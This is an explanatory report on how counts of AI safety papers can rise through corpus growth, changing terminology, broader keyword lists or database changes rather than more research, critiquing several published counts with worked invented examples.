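# Counting AI safety papers: telling growth in research from changes in terminology

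## What a paper count measures and how it can rise without more research

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or pursuing unintended goals. People usually measure its growth by counting papers, but their counts differ widely. Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, found that papers on responsible AI, a broader topic that includes fairness and privacy, rose 29% at six conferences from 2023 to 2024. Yearly totals in two forum posts, neither peer reviewed, imply that over the same period safety papers rose 146% on arXiv, where AI researchers post papers before peer review, and 266% at three large machine-learning conferences.

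All three counts could be accurate. They are based on different sets of papers, definitions and selection methods, and each of these can raise a total without anyone doing more safety research.

### What goes into a count

A corpus is the set of papers being searched, such as everything that certain conferences accepted or everything on arXiv under certain subject headings. Most counters find the safety papers in a corpus with either a keyword query or a classifier. A keyword query flags a paper when listed words or phrases appear in its title, abstract or keywords. Reuel's list for security papers, for example, includes "red teaming" and "adversarial attack" as well as the single words "safety" and "attacks". A classifier is a program, trained on examples or given written instructions, that determines whether a paper belongs to a topic, and it can flag a paper that contains none of the expected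 phrases. With either method, the published count is usually the number of flagged papers, including some flagged by mistake.

Four quantities describe how good the instrument is and what it has to work on:

- The true share, s, is the proportion of all papers in the corpus that belong to the topic under a stated definition.
- Recall, r, is the share of papers belonging to the topic that the instrument flags.
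- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of papers outside the topic that the instrument flags all the same.
- Precision is the share of flagged papers that really belong to the topic.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern wrongly flagged papers. Precision is the share of flagged papers that are on topic, while the false-positive rate is the share of off-topic papers that are flagged. Off-topic papers may make up nearly the whole corpus, and only a hundred papers may be flagged, so even a tiny false-positive rate can mean that many of the flagged papers are off topic.

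If the corpus holds N papers, then

flagged papers = N × [s × r + (1 − s) × f].

The term s × r covers the safety papers that the instrument flagged, and (1 − s) × f covers the other papers that it flagged by mistake. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021) give the same relation for shares, without the N, in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*. Quantification is the machine-learning term for estimating how common a class is in a set of items when the class of any single item doesn't matter. The formula gives an expected value, as *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) explains, so the number flagged in a given year will vary a little around it.

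Under this formula, the count can rise by 80% while the amount of safety research stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that a corpus holds 10,000 papers in each of two years, that 200 of them are safety papers, and that the false-positive rate is 0.2% in both years. In the earlier year, safety researchers use varied terms, and the keyword query matches 40% of their papers, or 80. It also matches 0.2% of the other 9,800, about 20, for a total of about 100. By the later year, the researchers have settled on the phrases in the query, and recall has risen to 80%. The query now matches 160 safety papers and about 20 others, for a total of about 180.

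### Five causes of a rising count

Higher recall is one way a paper count can rise from 100 to 180. The table shows five ways to reach roughly the same total, all with invented numbers.

| What changed | Papers in corpus | Safety papers in corpus | Recall | False-positive rate | Flagged papers | Precision | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10,000 | 200 | 40% | 0.2% | 100 | 80% | 1.0% |
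| More papers of every kind | 18,000 | 360 | 40% | 0.2% | 179 | 80% | 1.0% |
| Larger true share | 10,000 | 400 | 40% | 0.2% | 179 | 89% | 1.8% |
| New wording raises recall | 10,000 | 200 | 80% | 0.2% | 180 | 89% | 1.8% |
| Old words take on new meanings | 10,000 | 200 | 40% | 1.0% | 178 | 45% | 1.8% |
| Corpus gains a venue with 200 safety papers | 10,200 | 400 | 40% | 0.2% | 180 | 89% | 1.8% |

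Growth in the number of papers of every kind is nearly always one cause of a rising safety count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the newest edition of the annual survey to which Reuel's chapter belongs, puts AI publications in computer science at about 258,000 in 2024, up 6.3% on 2023 and more than double the roughly 102,000 in 2013. The size of this effect depends heavily on the corpus. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, together accepted about 35% more papers in 2024 than in 2023, so a safety count at those venues would have risen by about a third even if safety's share of accepted papers had stayed the same. The additional safety papers would be real, but there would also be more papers on other subjects.

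When most people say that a field is growing, they mean that its true share has risen. For AI safety, this means that a larger fraction of the papers in the corpus is about safety, under a definition that hasn't changed.

Vocabulary drift is change over time in the words that researchers use for the same work, or in the work that they mean by the same words. It includes both new wording that raises recall and old words that take on new meanings. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) measures change in meaning along three dimensions. The one that matters for a paper count is breadth, the diversity of contexts in which a word appears. As a keyword gains breadth, it starts to appear in papers that the person who chose it did not have in mind. If those papers fall outside the topic, f rises.

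Because safety papers are rare, a small rise in f can noticeably inflate the count. In the table, f rises from 0.2% to 1.0%, a change that would look negligible in most evaluations of a classifier, and this adds nearly 80 flagged papers. The same problem arises wherever people count rare things with an imperfect detector. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, adjusts its results with the same relation, since a judge model with a high false-positive rate would overstate those leanings.

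The remaining cause is a change in the corpus or the measuring instrument. The AI Index has used OpenAlex, an open bibliographic database, only since 2025, so figures from editions before and after the switch come from different databases. It also sorts papers with the latest version of an automatic classifier, whose topic list includes recent topics such as prompt engineering. Coverage can also change within one database. The share of AI publications with no known author country reached 39.3% in 2024, a spike that Stanford HAI thinks likely reflects changes in metadata coverage. The United States' share of publications fell by 3 percentage points in the same year, and some of that drop may have occurred because the database failed to record the affiliations on some American papers.

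If false positives are few enough to ignore, these causes multiply: the growth factor of the count is the product of the growth factors of corpus size (N), the true share of safety papers (s) and recall (r). For example, if the corpus grows by 35% and the true share and recall each grow by half, the count about triples, although the number of safety papers has only about doubled.

### Why a check of the flagged papers is not enough

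The natural way to test a count is to read some of the flagged papers and check whether they belong. This measures precision and works well for detecting old words used with new meanings, which lower precision in the table from 80% to 45%. It is nearly useless for telling better recall from real growth. The rows for a larger true share, new wording and a wider corpus all have the same number of flagged papers, precision and flagged share.

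Removing the mistakes by hand can make the problem worse. Reuel describes a human team that checked the papers found by keyword before counting them, which is good practice and should bring f close to zero. In the example with rising recall, the same check would remove the 20 mistakes from both years. The count would then go from 80 to 160, so the spurious growth would be 100% instead of 80%.

Reading the papers that the instrument did not flag can help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who read 1,000 unflagged papers from the later year would expect to find about 24 missed safety papers if the true share had doubled, but about 4 if recall had doubled. Reading 1,000 papers to find a handful is tedious, which is probably why researchers who publish counts report precision more readily than recall. The way to estimate both is to use a hand-labelled sample, meaning papers drawn from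 the corpus and judged by people under a written definition. The sample can also be used to correct the count. It is only as good as the judgments in it, so its makers should also report intercoder agreement, which is how often two people who label the same papers independently give the same label.

The sample has to include papers from more than one year. Schumacher and colleagues explain that most quantification methods allow the share of a class to change between the data used to build a classifier and the data it is applied to, but assume that the features of each class stay stable. A paper's features are mostly words, so vocabulary drift breaks this assumption, and recall measured on papers from 2019 is weak evidence of recall in 2025.

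Errors can also hide growth. If 30 of 10,000 papers concern safety, and recall is 40% and the false-positive rate 0.2% as before, the query flags 32 papers, 20 of them by mistake. If the number of safety papers then rises tenfold, to 300, the same query flags 139, only a little over four times as many. Both counts include about 20 false positives, which inflate the first count proportionally more. Precision rises from 38% to 86% even though the query hasn't changed, because precision also depends on how common the topic is. For that reason alone, a field will tend to show low precision in its early years.

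A count may also be right by luck. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes an imperfect classifier that gets the correct total of 1,000 because its false positives and misses cancel out. In the invented corpus, this would happen with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of about 0.41%, because the instrument would miss 40 of the 200 safety papers and wrongly flag 40 others. If the number of safety papers doubled to 400 in a later year, the same instrument would flag about 359 papers, a total 10% too low.

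### Relabelling and changing subject

Relabelling is describing an existing kind of work with a new topic name. A well-documented case comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. "Mechanistic interpretability" began as the name for an approach that tries to explain a network's behaviour through the detailed workings of its parts. Probing is a technique in which a researcher trains a small classifier on a network's internal activity to see whether information, such as the tense of a verb, can be read from it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing long predates mechanistic interpretability and that many now class it as a mechanistic method. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" would thus miss an old probing paper but might well find a new one that does much the same thing.

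Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrowest technical use requires a claim about causes, and a broader technical use covers any exploration of a model's internals. A cultural use refers to a particular movement of researchers, and the loosest use covers the whole field of interpretability. They also trace how researchers in natural language processing, who had their own interpretability tradition, came to embrace the loosest use, so the term spread to work that was already going on. They say interest in the subject grew at the same time, so a rising count of papers using the term cannot by itself show how much of the rise came from each change.

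Unlike a change in terminology, a change of subject counts as growth in safety research, whether the motive is conviction, funding or fashion. Suppose a researcher who publishes one paper a year used to make image classifiers faster and now studies how to supervise language models. One paper a year has moved into the topic, so s rises even if the corpus and the number of researchers stay the same size. One can check whether the content of the work changed by asking whether a reader applying the definition would still include the new paper if it used the older vocabulary.

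The test gives no clear answer in some cases. Someone who spent years finding small image changes that fool a classifier may now apply the same way of thinking to a new system, looking for prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its rules. Whether this is relabelling or a change of subject depends on which papers the definition of safety research includes. The definition also determines which term of the formula a relabelled paper affects. Probing papers that take up the new phrase raise recall if the definition includes probing, and raise the false-positive rate if it doesn't.

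"Real growth" has no meaning until somebody fixes a definition and applies it to every year. Otherwise, s can rise because the people counting have come to think of more things as safety, even if the papers have not changed. There is no standard definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University had to write its own for its almanac of research trends, because the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading repositories. Its definition covers research on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. ETO also requires safety to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an otherwise unrelated article does not qualify. This rule is especially useful against relabelling, because an author can easily add a couple of sentences about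 safety to an abstract.

A fixed definition is not necessarily the correct one. ETO describes its own as broad by design and asks readers to treat the resulting numbers as estimates. Somebody who cares only about the long-term dangers of very capable systems would use a narrower definition and could find a faster or slower trend in the same corpus, and both trends could be real. A fixed definition rules out trends caused by changing the definition partway through. The definition should also describe what the research is for, as ETO's does, because a list of topics alone will miss kinds of safety work that nobody had thought of when it was written.

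### Counts and shares

A paper count is the right figure for questions about volume, such as how much there is to read, how many reviewers a conference needs, or whether a subfield has enough papers to support a survey. It is only a rough guide to effort, because a paper may take two weeks or two years, and a group that splits one project into three papers triples its contribution to the count. A count of conference papers also excludes work that appears only as a blog post or a company report.

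The share of flagged papers, which is their number divided by N, the number of all papers in the corpus, helps show whether attention has moved towards safety. Dividing by N removes the effect of general growth in publishing, so the flagged share stays at 1.0% in the table's row for more papers of every kind. It corrects for nothing else, so the share still changes when recall or the false-positive rate changes, or when a specialist venue is added to the corpus.

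The number of safety papers and their share of all papers can move in opposite directions, and both measures can be correct. If safety papers increase from 200 to 300 while the corpus doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, the number of safety papers grows by 50% but their share falls from 2% to 1.5%. Shares also vary a good deal between venues, so the trend at one conference can be misleading. In the year when Reuel's total for six conferences rose 29%, the responsible-AI share fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML.

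## Fixed keyword lists in databases and conference proceedings

The simplest way to count AI safety papers is to write a list of words, search a database or a conference's proceedings for them, and add up the matches for each year. Researchers have published such counts since at least 2020. Their lists range from two phrases to 62 terms, and for the years up to 2019, the total from one list is about forty times the total from another.

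### Thirteen queries in three databases

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wanted numbers for a field that had plenty of surveys but little quantitative work. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly publications, and Google Scholar, which also covers preprints, for papers from 1985 to 2019. Instead of describing the whole field in one query, they wrote one for each topic:

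| Topic | What a paper had to contain |
|---|---|
| General | "AI safety" or "safe AI" |
| Explainability | "explainable", plus "AI", "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" |
| Interpretability | "artificial intelligence", plus "interpretability" or "interpretable" |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs altered to fool a model) | "adversarial examples" |
| AI ethics | "machine ethics", "AI ethics", "good AI" or "friendly AI"; or "risk" with "superintelligence"; or "AI" with "existential risk" |
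| AI policy | "AI governance" or "AI policy" |
| Fairness | "ethics", plus "algorithmic" or "AI", plus "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination" |
| Privacy | "privacy", plus "artificial intelligence" or "AI" |
| Value alignment (giving a system goals that match human values) | "ethics" and "artificial", plus "alignment problem" or "value alignment" |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | "AI", plus "reward gaming", "reward tampering", "reward hacking" or "wireheading" |
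| Safe exploration (learning by trial without catastrophic errors) | "safe exploration" and "AI" |
| Distributional shift (meeting data unlike the training data) | "distributional shift" and "artificial intelligence", plus "safety" or "generalization" |
| Interruptibility and corrigibility (accepting shutdown and correction) | "risk" and "AI", plus "corrigibility" or "interruptibility" |

The privacy query covered only titles, abstracts and keywords. The others covered every field of a database record.

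Juric and colleagues adjusted their queries in Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They call this figure purity, which is the same as precision. They don't give the sample sizes or an estimate of recall. Because they tuned the queries in Scopus and then reused them elsewhere, precision may well be lower in Google Scholar, where they found the quality of the material uneven. They also left out some topics, such as verifiability, because they couldn't find a query that gave clean results. Their count's coverage of the field therefore depends partly on which topics have a distinctive vocabulary.

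They found a significant increase in research since 2015. Research on AI ethics grew steadily from 2003 and much faster from 2010, while AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018. They chart the yearly numbers without stating a total, but "machine learning" appears 3,052 times as a keyword in their results, so the total is probably several thousand papers.

Interpretability, which includes explainability in this count, contributed most of the growth, and much of that work looks like ordinary applied machine learning. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most papers on technical safety, with 249, followed by *IEEE Access*, with 237. "Fuzzy systems" appears as a keyword 929 times and "genetic algorithms" 738 times. Many of these papers may present a model for a practical task and mention that people can understand how it works. Precision of 90% is quite possible if the definition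 of AI safety includes all work on interpretable models, but it would be much lower under a narrower definition. Someone using the narrower definition would also learn little from the total about topics with few papers, such as value alignment and reward hacking.

AI policy may appear to start late partly because earlier work used different terms. A lawyer writing about liability for robots in 2012 could easily have used neither "AI policy" nor "AI governance". Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their queries may overestimate or underestimate the field. They also mention errors from growth in the number of publishing outlets and from safety work that never reached those outlets, because researchers wrote blog posts or, like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose to keep most of their work private.

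### A search for the label "AI safety"

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, used only the general query from the table above, "AI safety" or "safe AI". They ran it on titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, for papers from 1995 to 20 June 2025, and analysed 608 records. Only 14 of these date from before 2017, with none at all between 1996 and 2010. The later years look like this:

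| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 19 | 31 | 38 | 47 | 45 | 86 | 198 | 120 |

Azmi and colleagues report rapid growth, "with 81.58% of all publications emerging over the last five years". This figure is the share of the 608 records that date from January 2021 to June 2025 (496 papers), not a growth rate. Any field that has grown steadily for a long time will have a high share of recent papers. If output grows by a constant factor g each year, the most recent t years contain about 1 − g^(−t) of all publications. Setting t to 4.5 years and the share to 81.58% gives a g of about 1.46, or growth of 46% a year. The yearly counts are consistent with this, rising from 31 papers in 2019 to 198 in 2024, an average of 45% a year. The growth was very uneven, with a slight dip in 2022 and a 130% rise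 in 2024.

Azmi and colleagues describe their 608 records as the most cited publications but don't say how many papers the query returned, so they may have left out papers with few citations. If they did, their count is too low for recent years, because new papers have had little time to collect citations. They removed duplicates and unrelated documents but report no precision. They meant to keep only original, peer-reviewed work, yet the final set contains 15 conference reviews, eight notes, three editorials, an erratum and a letter. It also includes 40 records from medical publications and 18 from energy publications. Some of these may be about using AI to make hospitals or power plants safer, not about the safety of AI itself.

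Even if every match were on topic, this query would measure how often authors use a label, because it finds a paper only if one of two phrases appears in the title, abstract or keywords. Juric and colleagues found steady growth in AI ethics from 2003 using a query that included older terms such as "machine ethics" and "friendly AI". The Scopus search for the label finds only one paper from before 2011, published in 1995. Researchers were evidently working on related problems under other names.

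Such a search can miss surveys that Juric and colleagues list as reviews of AI safety and its subfields, such as *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). None of these titles contains "AI safety" or "safe AI", so the query would find the papers only through their abstracts or keywords. Azmi and colleagues have only five records for 2014 and 2015 combined. If researchers doing similar work now add "AI safety" to their keywords, the search finds a larger share of that work, which raises the count.

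Searching for a list of topics returns far more results than searching for a label. Up to the end of 2019, Azmi and colleagues found 74 records, while Juric and colleagues counted 3,052 occurrences of a single keyword. The comparison is rough because Juric and colleagues searched more fields and more databases, and they may have counted a paper more than once if it matched several queries. But duplicates and database coverage are unlikely to explain more than a small part of the fortyfold gap. Most of it presumably comes from the extra topics in the longer list and from searching beyond the title, abstract and keywords.

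### The AI Index's count of responsible-AI papers

Reuel's count for the 2025 AI Index, which produced the 29% rise at the start of this report, covers papers that six conferences accepted. Besides ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, they are AAAI, which covers all of AI, and two specialist meetings: FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society. The team collected papers from conference websites and repositories and searched them for these 62 terms, before people checked the matches:

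| Category | Search terms |
|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | unfair, unfairness, discrimination, nondiscrimination, justice, group fairness, individual fairness, algorithmic fairness, representational fairness, fairness and bias, fair ML, fair data practices, bias mitigation, bias detection, equity in AI, ethical algorithm design |
| Privacy and data governance | confidentiality, anonymity, differential privacy, data privacy, inference privacy, privacy-preserving, privacy by design, machine unlearning, data protection, data governance, data integrity, data ethics, data transparency, data breach, secure data storage, trustworthy data curation |
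| Security | safety, security, cybersecurity, attacks, audits, adversarial learning, adversarial attack, red teaming, ethical hacking, AI incident, threat detection, fraud detection, vulnerability assessment, forensic analysis, security ethics |
| Transparency and explainability | transparency, interpretability, explainability, causality, audit, auditing, xAI, explainable AI, interpretable models, explainable models, model explainability, algorithmic transparency, causal reasoning, outcome explanation, human-understandable decisions |

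The list was designed for responsible AI, so much of it has little to do with AI safety. It also lacks any form of "alignment" or "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules), which is a bigger problem for anyone using the series to measure safety research. Papers on those subjects are counted only if they also contain a word such as "attacks" or "safety". Many papers on jailbreaks probably do, but a paper on how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors might contain none of the 62 terms.

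Without the human check, several terms would match too many unrelated papers to be useful. In machine learning, "discrimination" often means telling one class of data from another, and "causality" is a research area with many uses besides explaining a model.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the corresponding chapter in the next edition, continues the series with the same six conferences and adds a figure for 2025:

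| Year | Privacy and data governance | Fairness and bias | Transparency and explainability | Security and safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 39 | 57 | 89 | 162 | 329 |
| 2020 | 124 | 98 | 134 | 168 | 489 |
| 2021 | 150 | 150 | 189 | 215 | 644 |
| 2022 | 92 | 169 | 231 | 285 | 696 |
| 2023 | 213 | 212 | 393 | 276 | 992 |
| 2024 | 186 | 408 | 355 | 521 | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 248 | 462 | 405 | 641 | 1,521 |

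The categories add up to more than the totals because a paper can belong to several of them.

The total rose by 29% in 2024, but fairness papers rose by 92% and security and safety papers by 89%, while transparency papers fell by 10% and privacy papers by 13%. A team that used only one of the four keyword lists, with the same conferences and the same human check, could have reported anything from a decline to a near doubling. The security and safety column is the closest match for AI safety. Its count fell slightly in 2023, almost doubled in 2024 and rose by another 23% in 2025.

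In 2025, the total rose by 19%, but responsible AI's share of accepted papers fell at five of the six conferences. It fell from 13.4% to 8.0% at AAAI and from 9.0% to 8.0% at NeurIPS, and stayed at about 7.6% at ICLR. Growth in the overall number of accepted papers therefore seems to explain the whole increase. Stanford HAI describes the share at the four general conferences as flat since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.8% at NeurIPS and 3.4% at ICML that Reuel gave for 2023.

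The shares at the specialist conferences offer a rough test of recall, which neither edition reports. Nearly every paper at FAccT ought to be about responsible AI, yet the count includes only 69% of its papers in 2024 and 67% in 2025. At AIES the share fell from 63% to 55%. Some of the omitted papers may concern subjects outside the four categories, such as the effects of AI on jobs. But if most of them belong, the method misses about a third of relevant papers at FAccT and more at AIES. The drop at AIES could mean that authors have started using words that aren't on the list, or that the conference has moved to other subjects.

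The totals for 2019 to 2024 are identical in the two editions, which suggests that Stanford HAI kept the old figures and counted only 2025 afresh. If so, any change in the search or the human check between editions would affect only the 2025 total and look like growth or decline. The processing does appear to have changed. The 2025 edition attributed 669 of the 2024 papers to the United States and 268 to China, but the 2026 edition attributes 788 and 322, with the same total for that year. For 2025 it gives the United States 394 papers, exactly half the revised 2024 figure, and China 812. Such a reversal within a year would be remarkable, so it would be worth ruling out a change in how Stanford HAI assigns papers to countries before attributing it to a change in research.

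### How people choose keywords

The lists for AI safety and responsible AI overlap very little. Of the AI Index's 62 terms, only "discrimination", "interpretability" and "safety" also appear as terms in the queries of Juric and colleagues, and there only in combination with other words. This is partly because the topics differ. But in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) showed with an experiment that people choose different keywords even for the same topic.

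King and colleagues asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates at a highly selective college, to imagine 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare" from the weeks around the US Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare, President Obama's health insurance law. The participants had to list keywords that would select the posts about Obamacare and leave out the rest. They could look at a sample of the posts but no other source. The researchers then repeated the exercise with posts about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

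No two participants wrote the same list. The median participant listed eight keywords for Obamacare and seven for the bombing. Together, the participants produced 149 different keywords for Obamacare, 66% of which appeared on only one of the 43 lists. For the bombing, 59% of the keywords appeared on only one list.

To find out whether this mattered, King and colleagues retrieved posts with each of the 43 lists on the bombing and measured the average sentiment of each set by scoring every word as negative, neutral or positive. Depending on the list, a researcher would have concluded that the posts were very negative, slightly negative or fairly positive. Lists with words about the attack retrieved posts expressing grief and anger, whereas others retrieved posts expressing community spirit. A count of papers can be biased in the same way if the number of papers a list catches is growing at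 a different rate from the number it misses.

This finding may not fully apply to AI safety, because the participants were students recalling words for a news event. A researcher with ten years in a field and a week to write the list will surely do better. But King and colleagues give a reason why expertise may help less than one would hope. Psychologists have found that seeing a few items from a set makes it harder to recall the others, so the first keywords on a page can keep a researcher from thinking of more. People are still good at recognising a relevant word when they are shown it. Almost all the words that only one participant thought of were plainly relevant.

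King and colleagues therefore propose that a computer should suggest keywords and a person should choose among them. The user starts with a reference set of documents known to be on topic and a larger set to search. Classifiers are trained to tell the two sets apart, and the documents in the larger set that they misclassify as reference documents are likely to be on topic. The program ranks the words that distinguish these documents from the rest of the larger set, and the user picks the useful ones. In a test on the Boston Marathon bombing, a single run without human help suggested "prayforboston", "fbi" and "victim". But it also listed "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, as a word indicating other subjects, so a person still needs to check the words. For a count over many years, one could run the program separately on papers from each period, which would find terms that authors no longer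 use.

### Frozen and updated lists

Even a very good keyword list becomes less accurate as vocabulary changes, which King and colleagues call "conversational drift". They give the example of supporters of "gay marriage" who began to call it "marriage equality". A search for the old phrase would have missed many of the supporters but fewer of the opponents. After the Boston bombing, many people switched from the hashtag #BostonBombings to #BostonStrong. Academic vocabulary changes more slowly, but the effect on a search is the same.

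Keeping the original keyword list instead of revising it applies the same terms to every year and prevents the maintainer from adding words to produce a trend, but the list's recall still changes. The query "adversarial examples" will lose recall if researchers who once wrote about altered images now write about jailbreaks. The query "AI safety" gains recall as the label spreads to work that previously didn't use it, and would lose recall again if the label went out of fashion. Stanford HAI already writes of "AI safety and/or security institutes" when it describes the government bodies that test AI systems. A fixed list can therefore understate growth if its terms are falling out of use, or overstate it if they are becoming more common.

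Updating a keyword list keeps it current with the language, but each added term can raise the count even if the amount of research hasn't changed. The job-market figures in the AI Index rely on a list that has expanded in this way. Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements, classifies an advertisement as an AI job if it mentions at least one of more than 300 skills. According to Stanford HAI, Lightcast added 24 skills for the 2026 edition and set up a new group for AI agents, which combines new entries with older ones such as "chatbot". For the same set of advertisements, adding skills can raise the count of AI jobs but never lower it. If an analyst applied the longer list only to the newest year, some of the apparent growth would come from the 24 additions.

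The way to avoid this is to run every version of the list over all years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team wrote a list in 2020 and added terms to it in 2025:

| Lists used | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old list for both years | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| New list for both years | 120 | 270 | 2.25 |
| Old list for 2020, new list for 2025 | 100 | 270 | 2.7 |

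The last row is the mistake. Its growth factor of 2.7 multiplies the growth on the old list (1.5) by the enlargement of the 2025 count under the new list (1.8). Running both lists over both years reveals the second factor and shows that papers found only through the added terms rose from 20 to 120. Those are the ones to read. If they describe work that the old list would have found under its former name, the team has found vocabulary drift. If they describe problems that hardly anyone worked on in 2020, most of the increase is real, provided that the definition of the field covers them.

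The growth factors of 1.5 and 2.25 are not lower and upper limits. The old list could exaggerate growth if its terms became more fashionable. The new list is likely to exaggerate it because people add terms that are prominent when they revise the list. A term that was common in 2015 but had disappeared by 2020 would be on neither list, so papers that used it would be missing from the counts for the early years. A team revising its list should therefore look for forgotten terms as well as new ones, and should never delete a term merely because it has fallen out of use.

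This problem arose in nanotechnology before it did in AI safety. In 2008, Porter and colleagues published a keyword strategy for finding nanotechnology papers, and in 2013 Arora and colleagues published an update.

For AI safety, running every list over all years would take little work. Juric and colleagues, Azmi and colleagues and Reuel all published their search terms, so anyone with access to Scopus and the six conferences' proceedings could search both with all three lists. Running the searches on the same day would be best, because databases add and correct old records. A search for papers from 2019 may return more of them now than in January 2020, when Juric and colleagues collected their data.

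## arXiv searches by research direction

Juric and colleagues divided AI safety into thirteen topics and wrote a query for each. In 2026, an author on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers post, did much the same on arXiv for 23 research directions, including interpretability, governance and AI control. The dataset has not been peer reviewed, but it extends to mid-2026, and its author is unusually frank about what went wrong with the queries. The figure of a 146% rise on arXiv from 2023 to 2024 comes from its yearly totals.

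### How the searches work

For each direction, the author joined several synonyms with OR, so a paper counts if its title or abstract contains any one of them. The search for work on training models from human preferences, for example, combines "RLHF", "reward models", "DPO" and "preference optimization". Each search covers only certain arXiv subject categories. The one for adversarial attacks includes cryptography and security (cs.CR) and computer vision (cs.CV), and the one for governance includes computers and society (cs.CY). Each paper counts towards the year it was submitted, from 2015 to the first half of 2026.

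Every count in the dataset links to the exact search, so anyone can rerun it and check for mistakes that are hard to see from the total alone. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) needed a corrected version because faulty code had excluded relevant papers. The fault is explained in the paper's public code repository.

Category filters remove many irrelevant papers, but they can lower recall when a subject moves to other categories. Much of the early work on adversarial attacks was about images, but much of the newer work is about prompts for language models, which authors often file under computation and language (cs.CL). A filter limited to cs.CR and cs.CV would miss any jailbreak paper filed only under cs.CL.

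Besides the 23 separate searches, the author ran one combined search for phrases specific to safety, counting each paper once. The table shows the results for the combined search and for two of the directions.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined search | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |
| Change on previous year | | +22% | +108% | +146% | +74% |
| Interpretability (narrow query) | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
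| RLHF | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |

The combined total rose almost elevenfold in four years, or about 82% a year, while the AI Index's count of security and safety papers at six conferences tripled. The arXiv total for 2021 to 2025 is 7,672 papers, compared with about 3,000 in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a forum dataset built by following citations.

The author recommends using the combined series for the field as a whole. It is better than adding up the directions, but it is still a keyword query, and its recall and false-positive rate can change from year to year. The author rates each direction's noise as low, medium or high, which is useful but much less informative than measured precision.

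### Wider queries and double counting

While revising the dataset, the author replaced exact phrases with lists of synonyms, extended the searches to cover both titles and abstracts, and adjusted the categories direction by direction. According to the author, much of the apparent jump in the counts for individual directions came from broadening the queries, not from growth in the field.

The final version uses the same query for every year, but some of the terms are recent enough to exaggerate growth. Researchers introduced a method called direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023, so adding "DPO" to the query can raise the counts for 2023 onwards but not the count for 2021.

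Adding up the counts for all directions is also a problem, because a paper that matches three directions is counted three times. The total equals the number of distinct papers times the average number of directions each one matches. In an invented example, 100 papers match an average of 1.2 directions in one year, and 200 papers match an average of 1.8 in a later year. The total triples from 120 to 360, while the number of papers only doubles.

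Some overlap is unavoidable, since a researcher might use interpretability tools to study a reward model. But in this dataset, some directions are also entirely contained in others. Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback that an AI gives according to written principles, is part of the RLHF direction. Activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, is part of interpretability. The alignment direction overlaps with nearly everything. One new paper on constitutional AI can therefore add three to the sum, and if the method became popular, the sum would make the field appear to grow much faster than it did. The author plots the sum next to the combined series to show how much the overlap inflates it.

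### Words that match too many papers

The query for interpretability originally included the word "interpretability" on its own, which matched papers from almost every part of machine learning, since anyone who proposes a new model can claim that it is easy to interpret. When the author removed that term and kept "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing", the count fell severalfold.

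If the removed papers were off topic, most of the papers in the old count were false positives. The count's trend would then have followed the growth of machine learning in general more closely than the growth of interpretability research.

The narrower query, by contrast, misses older interpretability research that used other terms, such as work on which parts of an image a classifier responds to. It also relies on terms that have become more popular. Saphra and Wiegreffe described how the term "mechanistic interpretability" came to be applied to work already under way. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, became a common tool for studying language models only around 2023.

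The yearly growth rate of the interpretability curve increased throughout, from 17% in 2022 to 54% in 2023, 106% in 2024 and 156% in 2025. The author argues that the curve's shape matters more than its level, but describes that shape as a steady exponential rise, which would require a constant growth rate. Some of the acceleration is probably real, but the same pattern would appear if the query were finding a growing share of the relevant papers. Reading a sample of the 2021 and 2025 papers that match only the bare word would help show how much relevant work the narrow query misses in each year.

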